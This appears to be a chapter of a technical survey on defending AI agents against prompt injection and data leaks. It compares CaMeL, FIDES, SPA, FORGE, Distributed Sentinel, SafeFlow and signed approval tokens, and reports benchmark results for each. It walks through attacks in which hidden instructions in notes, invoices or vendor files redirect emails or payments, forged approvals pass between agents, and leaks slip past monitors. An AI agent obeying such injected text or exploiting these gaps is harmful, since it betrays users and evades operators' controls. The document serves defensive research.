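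Auto mode goes further: its classifier can approve a call that would otherwise have waited for a person. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial improvement over skipping every check, but arguably a regression from reviewing every action carefully. Letting a model grant permission is reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse and a human reviewer would realistically approve nearly everything.

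Anthropic has since reduced the classifier's discretion, so it should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The restriction still depends on the classifier recognising that a call would send code or secrets outside.

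## Keeping untrusted text out of the plan: CaMeL

A model judge checks tool calls that another model may have chosen after reading an attacker's text. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that chooses the calls. That model writes the whole plan from the user's request before the system opens any email or document. Ordinary software then runs the plan, and a second model with no tools reads the untrusted material.

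### The dual-model pattern

The idea comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who proposed splitting an assistant into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't call tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

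Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize `$VAR1`, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model, which has received only the names, then outputs a request to display `$VAR2` to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot delete anything.

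The quarantined model's answer must not reach the privileged model either, because a summary can carry an injection as the email can. Willison allowed an exception for answers that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He still called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks text between the models defeats it. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who persuades the user to paste hostile text into the request.

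CaMeL's developers found another flaw. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Someone who can edit the notes could trick it into returning a different address, and the assistant would send the document there.

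### One request, step by step

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the developers chose a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
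address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model finishes the program before any line of it runs. A custom interpreter then runs it, calls the tools and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but they are provenance labels and work differently from the capabilities Hardy recommended. In the example, the interpreter records that `address` came from the quarantined model's reading of `notes`. If outsiders can edit the notes, the address is untrusted too.

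Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call. An email policy might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If the notes contain Bob's real address and Bob is allowed to read the document, the email is sent. If an attacker has replaced the address, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it.

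An attacker who changes the document's name in the notes could still make the assistant send Bob a different file. If Bob has permission to read it, this policy allows the email, even though the user never asked to send that file. The attacks on NOMOS that sent money to someone the user had paid before exploited a similar gap.

CaMeL may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the request but not the notes.

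### What hostile text can still change

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An instruction hidden in the meeting notes can't add a step that deletes the notes. If the plan contains an `if`, hostile text may affect which branch runs, but both branches were already in the plan.

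The plan itself does not protect the values passed to each step in this way. Their protection depends on the policies, and Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that this part of CaMeL's security is only as good as the policy written for each tool.

The refund service could use this design because its routine hardly varies. A fixed program could read the email, have a quarantined model extract the order number and the amount, look up the order and issue the refund. Text in the email could no longer add an action. But the customer would still supply the amount, so the service would still need the $100 check.

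An attack can cause harm without adding a step to the program or using a forbidden value. For example, an email can trick the quarantined model into writing a false summary, which the program then displays as planned. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL's developers also acknowledge some remaining side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak. An observer who can detect which branch of a program ran, for instance, may learn something about the private data that determined the branch.

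CaMeL's developers say it has not solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and asking users to approve doubtful tool calls can cause approval fatigue. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't rely on more AI, but he was nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies.

Policies that examine one call at a time also can't express some rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so no check on an individual call can detect the violation. CaMeL can detect other violations, but sometimes only late in the plan. If the last step disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeL detects this only at that step, after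 the operator has paid to run all the earlier ones.

CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and searches for a path through them that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

### The cost of planning before reading

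Researchers usually test these designs with AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Pairing each task with every attack goal in its setting gives 949 combinations in version 1.2.2. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

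Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

Part of the loss comes from tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) puts about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this group. A typical request is to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The privileged model has to write its program without knowing what those tasks are. It can include a branch for something it expects, such as creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting, but not for an item it didn't foresee. Letting the model read the list would solve the problem, but an attacker who could add an item to the list could then add a step to the plan.

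Planning first also makes more work for developers. The program has to extract fields from tool output that the privileged model has seen no example of, so developers must describe the output's exact format in advance. Ordinary agents can work out the format when they receive the result. Both the original evaluation of CaMeL and the one by Peters-Gill and colleagues needed these extra descriptions.

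Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. None of the loss came from refused calls, because the researchers had switched off all policies on values. The results are hard to compare with the original seven-point loss because these tasks involve more delegation than AgentDojo's, but stronger models do seem to cope better with planning first.

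### Planning one step at a time: FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent choose each step after the previous one has finished. It labels data for trustworthiness and for secrecy, and Costa and colleagues define how the labels combine. Anything derived from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Suppose an agent summarises a supplier's email together with an internal budget:

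| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Budget | Trusted | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Ben, Chloe |

A program checks these labels before every tool call. One policy allows an action with consequences only if untrusted data had no part in choosing it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. An operator can combine them so that the recipient must come from a trusted source but the text of the message doesn't have to. The agent could then send the summary to Ben if the user named him. It couldn't send the summary to Dev, who may not read the supplier's email, or to an address it found in that email.

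The same rule applies to the text the agent's own model has read. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and the policies block most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in named variables, as in Willison's pattern, and leaves trusted data visible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of that pattern. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent look inside a variable if it needs to, but the agent then loses permission for some later actions.

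As a compromise for tasks that depend on what the agent reads, FIDES also lets the agent query an isolated model about a variable and restrict the answer to yes or no. If the question is whether an email requests a meeting, the agent receives one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy may then let the agent create the event, with the details still hidden in a variable. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but the yes-or-no answer couldn't make the agent send a payment unless it was already deciding whether to send one.

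Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the label policies on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers had manually removed cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attack will use, and an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted could get past the policies.

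The table below shows the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, label policies | FIDES, label policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policies alone stopped these attacks. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, though much less than half of it in banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. Travel was the exception. Its policies allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost no usefulness, while GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Across all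 settings, it completed an average of 16% more tasks with o1 than the ordinary agent did under the same policies.

The evaluation left out yes-or-no answers, so their effect on the results is unknown. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which take time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it efficient.

One of the successes shows that labels don't ensure that a decision is sensible. The user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and therefore hidden, but the amounts and dates were visible. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, because only trusted data had influenced the action.

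### Agents that remember: SPA

Many agents keep results from one request for use in the next. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. If the planning model reads the saved invoice, the hidden instruction can change Tuesday's plan. Even with the correct plan, the agent may send the money to the attacker's account.

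SPA stores each result with its labels. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only descriptions of the stored results, such as "invoice details" and a list of fields. It writes one complete plan, in a language much more limited than Python, and never revises it. While the plan runs, it can retrieve a stored value along with its original labels.

A checking program follows the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. It applies them to decisions as well as data, so a step inside an `if` is untrusted whenever the condition depends on untrusted data. This is stricter than CaMeL's guarantee, which lets hostile text affect which branch runs. If the check fails, SPA abandons the request. CaMeLoT would let the model try again, but Girrens and Wang don't want a model to keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

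They tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which splits each task into two to five requests.

| Benchmark and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

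The label checks reduced the number of tasks SPA completed by almost half. On the original AgentDojo, they prevented only four successful attacks in 949 attempts. Planning first may already have stopped most of the others, but some may have failed because of the model itself, since Girrens and Wang didn't test the same model without any defence. The 0.2% in the last row represents two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

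These results also provide little evidence about attacks hidden in stored values. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read those values, the attack success rate on AgentDojo-MQ was still only 0.6%. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks, which target the agent as it reads a tool's output, hardly test this danger. The results do show that stored results can still be useful when their values are hidden from the planning model. With the label checks on, plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

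In the invoice example, if the payment tool accepts only trusted input, SPA will refuse to pay even a genuine invoice, because the account number came from outside. Girrens and Wang suggest requiring trusted data only for certain arguments, or marking a value as trusted after an explicit check. For an invoice, the check could compare the account number with the company's own list of suppliers.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of the installed tools from the planning model, which would prevent tool poisoning. The model then invents the tools it needs, and another step matches them to real ones. This matching failed in about three quarters of trials, and SPA completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo's tasks even without label checks.

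### One agent's data, another agent's instructions

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In a multi-agent system, an agent's "user" may be another agent, whose message can contain untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed even when every agent uses CaMeL.

Their system had a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans correctly, and neither agent's privileged model read the planted instruction. But the coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged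 model treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the details to the attacker.

The false approval in the refund service travels the same way, from a customer's email to the payment agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that when agents call one another as tools, the system can't guarantee control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely put tool results into their messages.

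Running CaMeL in each agent still helps a great deal. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the remaining successful attacks involved boundary laundering. The rate for Claude Fable 5 fell from 1.5% to zero, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. These rates are now too low for the benchmark to measure how much CaMeL adds to a current model. However, the benchmark used fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded far more often against recent models.

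To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data separately, and the data keeps its labels as it moves between agents. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, and the success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. In the refund service, the payment agent would receive a fixed instruction to issue a refund, with the order number and amount as separate data. The customer's claim that a manager had approved $900 could no longer act as an instruction, but $900 could still be passed as the amount.

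## Checking the history of an action across several agents: FORGE

Suppose a company lets an agent read its customer list and post messages to a public channel. A gateway that checks one call at a time allows both calls because neither breaks a rule by itself, so the agent can post the list. Microsoft's toolkit can miss leaks of this kind for the same reason.

Splitting the work between agents hides the leak further. If a research agent reads the list and a marketing agent posts it, neither agent makes both calls. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with three agents, in which one retrieves sensitive text, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. By the last step the text may look nothing like the original file, so a filter that searches outgoing messages for known phrases may miss it.

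To catch such a leak, a gateway needs a record of what led up to each action, across all the agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that keeps this record and checks each proposed action against it.

### Events and their order

FORGE treats a running system as a collection of events, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Some events, such as sending an email, are actions, which have outside effects or matter for security. FORGE can stop an action before it takes effect.

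A log with timestamps shows which events came earlier, but not which ones could have influenced an action. FORGE instead uses a form of the happens-before relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1978 for distributed computer systems. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- The same agent, user or tool produced both, in that order.
- The earlier event is a message, and an agent received it before producing the later event.
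- The earlier event is a tool call and the later one is its result, or the earlier event is a result that went into the later one.

The links also form chains. If a document happens before a summary and the summary happens before an email, the document happens before the email. But if a mail agent opens a stranger's message at 10:00 and a finance agent that has received nothing from the mail agent sends a report at 10:01, the two events are unrelated, even though a log would list one before the other.

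FORGE stores the events and their links as an event graph. It collects them through hooks, pieces of code inserted where the agents' software calls a model, runs a tool or passes a message. The hooks also pause each action until a policy engine returns a verdict. The engine first waits until its copy of the graph includes everything that led up to the action, so that a slow update can't cause it to miss part of the history.

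### From a vendor's document to an outside email

In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document |
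| v3 | The tool returns the document, including the hidden instruction |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool to read a sensitive internal file |
| v5 | The tool returns the file |
| v6 | The agent tries to send an email to an outside address |

Operators write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule starts with a conclusion, followed by `:-`, which means "if", and then the conditions, with commas meaning "and". This policy blocks outside messages that depend on both untrusted and sensitive data:

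```text
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The rule with `DependsOn` is recursive (it uses `Tainted` to define `Tainted`), so the label spreads along a chain of dependencies of any length. The rules for `HasSecret` work the same way.

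When the agent attempts v6, the engine has these facts:

```text
ExternalSend(v6).
UntrustedInput(v3).
SensitiveInput(v5).
DependsOn(v6, v3).
DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

It can then derive the verdict in five steps:

| Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| `Tainted(v3)` | v3 is untrusted input |
| `Tainted(v6)` | v6 depends on v3, which is tainted |
| `HasSecret(v5)` | v5 is sensitive input |
| `HasSecret(v6)` | v6 depends on v5, which has a secret |
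| `Deny(v6)` | v6 is an outside message, is tainted and has a secret |

FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the operator's default. The check always finishes and is deterministic, so the same facts always give the same verdict.

The result is the same if the agent passes its notes to a second agent that sends the email. The notes become another event, which depends on v3 and v5, and the email depends on the notes, so the recursive rules take one more step. Rewording the notes doesn't change the result, because the labels are attached to events rather than to their wording.

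However, the `Deny` rule requires both labels, so the policy would allow an agent that had read nothing untrusted to post the customer list by mistake. An operator could delete the `Tainted` condition, but then an agent that had read any sensitive file could not send anything outside the company.

A policy can also require that certain actions happened earlier and in the right order. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to a coding agent that could publish code to a shared server. The policy allowed the agent to publish only if a security scan had passed after every recent edit. It would block an agent that scanned first and edited afterwards, because the edit isn't in the scan's history. In their demonstration, FORGE stopped the agent from publishing a database query with a security flaw. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and rewrote the query.

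### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as its hooks intercept every action the policy covers. The hooks intercept tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but code that opens a network connection at a lower level bypasses them. An agent that writes and runs its own programs might therefore get around FORGE, much as it might get around Microsoft's toolkit.

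The recorded facts also have to be accurate. If the graph lacks the link between the vendor's document and the email, the policy can't take the document into account. The link could be missing if a tool started several tasks at once and FORGE checked an action before their messages were added to the graph. Someone must also have labelled the vendor's document as untrusted and the internal file as sensitive.

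Finally, the policy has to express what its author meant. FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues tested five such translations of the τ²-bench airline policy, each on 15 customer conversations that had not been used to create it. All 15 conversations were completed under the hand-written policy and under two of the translations, but only 10 were completed under the worst translation.

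All five had passed a check that their verdicts on recorded conversations matched those of a model judge. In seven of the eight failures, the policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. A common mistake was requiring a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, when the airline required one only for travel insurance claims. The recordings contained no cancellation that the policy should have allowed, so a rule that refused every cancellation looked correct.

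### Over-tainting

FORGE can't detect which parts of the input a model used to produce an output, so it treats each output as dependent on every message the model received. This is the safe choice, since a missing link could let an attack through, but it leads to over-tainting, in which harmless actions inherit labels from data that didn't affect them. For example, if an agent reads a vendor's brochure and an internal budget, and the user then asks it to email a lunch time to an outside guest, the policy above would block the email.

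Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect on the AgentDojo benchmark by enforcing two policies with FORGE. The first, from FIDES, blocks most consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The second, which they call a provenance policy, checks where each argument of a call came from, so it still allows an email if the address appears in the user's request or the operator's records.

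The provenance policy also requires the user to have asked for that type of action, such as a deletion. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the tool's listing and compares it with the one the agent chose. Without this comparison, an attacker could have the agent delete a different file from the same list, and checking the name's origin wouldn't reveal the switch because both names come from that list.

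The results below average five full runs of the benchmark with GPT-4o. In every setting, the agent's software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The last column excludes attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful even though FORGE had blocked all the attacker's calls.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
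| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The FIDES policy refused at least one action in 59% of the harmless runs, and the agent completed only 10 of those 287 tasks. The provenance policy did so in 31% of the harmless runs, and the agent completed 36 of those 151 tasks. Checking arguments separately therefore removed much of the over-tainting with no clear loss of security, although about a fifth of the tasks were still lost.

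This comparison is a little unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues used its policy with AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the hidden variables that recovered some of the lost usefulness in most of Costa and colleagues' tests. The provenance policy also has some rules that closely fit AgentDojo's tasks, such as the one for selecting a file, so it might do worse on other tasks.

Every attack that succeeded against either policy aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply, and FORGE doesn't check replies. The attacks were fixed, not adaptive. An operator who can tolerate some successful attacks may be better off with the much simpler list of tools, which preserved more of the agent's usefulness.

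### Five trials and an approval step

Palumbo and colleagues also ran a version of the vendor example with GPT-4.1-mini. The injected text was disguised as notice of a mandatory audit and told the agent to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only defense was a prompt rule against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

They then tested FORGE in three settings, again with five trials each. One used the policy derived above. The other two used a classic military policy, under which an agent may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to people with the same clearance or higher. No plans leaked in any setting, and the agent completed a harmless email task every time.

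Five trials of one attack mainly show that the hooks work and still let the agent finish ordinary tasks. The prompt rule failed completely with a small, older model, but this is weak evidence about how it would perform with newer ones.

The approval test used MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. Only one of the agents may query the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. That agent must be working for a user with permission, and the history of its current session must include a supervisor's approval.

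The system made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Every answer was correct in both conditions. FORGE blocked 40 queries, after which the agent obtained approval and tried again, but the refusal message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until it succeeded. The test therefore shows that FORGE can enforce an approval step, but not that the supervisor assessed each request carefully.

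The retries increased the average time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The verdicts themselves are fast, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side when 32 agents ran at once. These figures come from customer service conversations, and a long session produces a larger graph, which may take longer to evaluate.

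Refusals can also help an agent. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, FORGE increased the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. It blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 conversations, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those 68.

### Rules that another department holds: Distributed Sentinel

FORGE can only use the facts it has, and in a large company the fact it needs may be in another department's files. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a secret project called Titan. A research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. A marketing agent receives the log and mentions the fix in an email to customers. Both agents follow their own departments' rules, but the marketing agent cannot tell that the project's name is confidential.

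Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, runs a small program called a sidecar beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. When the research agent sends the log, its sidecar attaches a signed token that points to the Titan record and lists its restrictions. Before the marketing agent emails customers, its sidecar checks with the research department's sidecar whether information from that record may leave the company. It may not, so the marketing agent's sidecar blocks the email.

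The answer is always yes or no, so the departments don't have to share their files. A malicious sidecar could still extract more information by sending many queries. The token also stays with the information when an agent rewrites it. If an agent turns the Titan fix into "improved login security", a keyword filter will miss it, but the token still points to Titan.

Wu and Gong tested the design on 200 simulated workflows, 160 of which would break a company rule. Eight models, each given only its own department's rules, carried out between 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 97.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the violations. With Distributed Sentinel, the range was 3.1% to 6.2%. The models' instructions left out the rules that mattered, so the high rates without Distributed Sentinel don't mean that the models ignored their instructions.

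False alarms are a bigger concern. In a separate comparison, Distributed Sentinel caught 96% of the violations, while a GPT-5.4 judge that considered one action at a time caught 74%. But the published precision and accuracy imply that Distributed Sentinel blocked about 11 of the 40 harmless workflows, and the judge blocked none. Wu and Gong made the harmless workflows resemble violations, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms. Participants in their user study expected Distributed Sentinel to block less than 2% of legitimate operations, which still looks optimistic.

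Most of the remaining violations got through because the system failed to match an agent's words to the right record. A small language model does this matching, so the verdicts are less predictable than the rules behind them. The matching also accounts for about 90 of the 106 milliseconds of delay per action.

Distributed Sentinel assumes that no attacker controls the agents, so it isn't designed to stop prompt injection. It also can't enforce a restriction that employees know about unless some department has recorded it in a form the software can read.

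### When models supply the evidence: SafeFlow

SafeFlow relies more on language models. A model marks a request with labels from a fixed list of seven, such as access to credentials or sending data outside. Ordinary software copies the labels along as agents divide the task and exchange messages, while a model summarises the relevant history at each step. SafeFlow holds irreversible actions until the whole workflow is ready for review. It then applies fixed rules to detect forbidden paths, such as one from a password file to an outside email.

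Only the rules, not the model, can release an action, but the rules work on what the model has written down. If the model fails to recognise that a file is sensitive, the path has no starting point and the email may go out. The model may also describe the same request differently on another run, which can change the verdict. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and claim deterministic verdicts only for fixed records.

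Across 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The rate was 27.5% with the best of three other defences, all of which examined only the prompt and the pending action. Agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 95% without it.

Attacks designed to hide the labels, disguise the tools or spread the work over more agents succeeded against SafeFlow in 21–25% of cases. Injected text aimed at SafeFlow's own model had less effect, raising the attack success rate from 12.7% to at most 15.4%. Dai and colleagues give a confidence interval of 9.9% to 16.2% for the main result, but it reflects only the choice of test cases. They don't report how often the verdict changes when the same workflow runs twice, which an operator would want to know before relying on SafeFlow.

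SafeFlow is also slow, adding an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. However, it can detect sensitive content that nobody has labelled in advance, which FORGE's fixed rules can't.

FORGE lets an operator use a model's judgement as one condition in a Datalog rule. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asked a personal assistant agent when its owner was free. The draft reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a client. A model flagged these details, FORGE blocked the reply, and the assistant sent one that gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a single missed detail would breach privacy, and they have not established how often such a check fails when someone tries to fool it.

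## Forged approvals between agents: a four-agent experiment

A gateway that holds an action until someone approves it must verify that the approval is real. The Rego policy for refunds checks the operator's own records for an approval. But in many multi-agent systems, an approval is just a message that one agent writes and the next one reads. An attacker who can forge or influence that message can use the next agent's authority.

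Early multi-agent frameworks had little protection against this. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three of them with models from 2024. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time on average, depending on how they coordinated their agents, while standard prompt injections almost never worked. The attacker disguised the text as a routine status report. The agent that read the page passed the report on, and the coordinating agent trusted it because it came from another agent in the system. Some runs ended in harm even though one agent had refused to take part or had identified the code as dangerous.

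Triedman and colleagues didn't test any defences. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, put an independent check before the final action. They also measured separately whether an attack compromised an agent and whether it caused harm.

### Four agents and two attacks

The system handles requests to act on a database holding the headers of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves a document and summarises it, the Validator reads the summary and decides whether to approve the action, and the Executor carries it out, making real changes to the database. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model (Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters), so the other two are closer to ordinary programs than to agents. The 60 tasks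 cover 13 types of action, and 36 of the tasks are labelled safe and 24 unsafe.

In what Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, a compromised program replaces the Validator and forges an approval without calling the model. In the other attack, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document containing a forged approval, a confidence score and a false claim about its origin. The Validator then receives the Researcher's summary without information about where the document actually came from.

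Two protections guard the Executor. One is a signed token that must accompany every approval. Its signature is a code computed from the token's contents and a secret key, so nobody can alter the token without the key and still have a valid signature. The other is a policy check, which decides whether the action is permitted regardless of what the Validator concluded. Together they work roughly like this:

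```text
run the action only if
    the token's signature is valid
    and the token is for this task and these resources
    and nobody has used the token before
    and the policy allows the action
```

### A bypassed Validator and a blocked action

Safin and colleagues use two measures, both calculated only on tasks labelled unsafe:

```text
Unsafe Action Rate   = unsafe tasks that ran / all unsafe tasks

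Judgment Bypass Rate = attacked unsafe tasks in which the
                       Validator's review was bypassed
                       / all attacked unsafe tasks
```

They ran each task three times with different random seeds, so every row below covers 72 trials of unsafe tasks and 108 of safe ones.

| Attack | Protections | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
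| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the protections on, memory poisoning bypassed the Validator every time, but no unsafe action ran. The Unsafe Action Rate alone doesn't separate this result from the two hijacking rows, in which the Validator did its own review and rejected every unsafe task. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize attack success rates in general, because a rate measured only at the end can't distinguish an attack that failed at the first agent from one that spread through several agents before something blocked it.

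The difference matters to an operator because a compromised Validator might next approve a harmful action that the policy permits. Yang and colleagues also distinguish containment from recovery, and found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly. Here, blocking the action contained the attack, but someone would still have to find and repair the Validator.

The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 59.3% to 49.1%. Safin and colleagues attribute this to variation in the Validator's judgement, and the confidence intervals overlap. The protections don't explain the fall because they can only block more tasks.

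### What a signature proves

To separate the effects of the two protections, Safin and colleagues repeated the poisoning attack with only one switched on at a time. The attacker held the signing key. With only the token, the results were the same as with no protection, and every unsafe action ran. With only the policy check, no unsafe action ran. They ran this test with a single seed, but more runs would probably add little, since anyone with the key can produce a valid signature for an improper approval.

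Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, such as someone who writes a malicious document, although Safin and colleagues leave that test for later work. Tokens can also limit an approval to one task and prevent its reuse. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a similar design that Microsoft accepted for its Agent Governance Toolkit in September 2026. That design ties each approval to a specific action and refuses the action if something goes wrong. Payment protocols also use signed authorisations.

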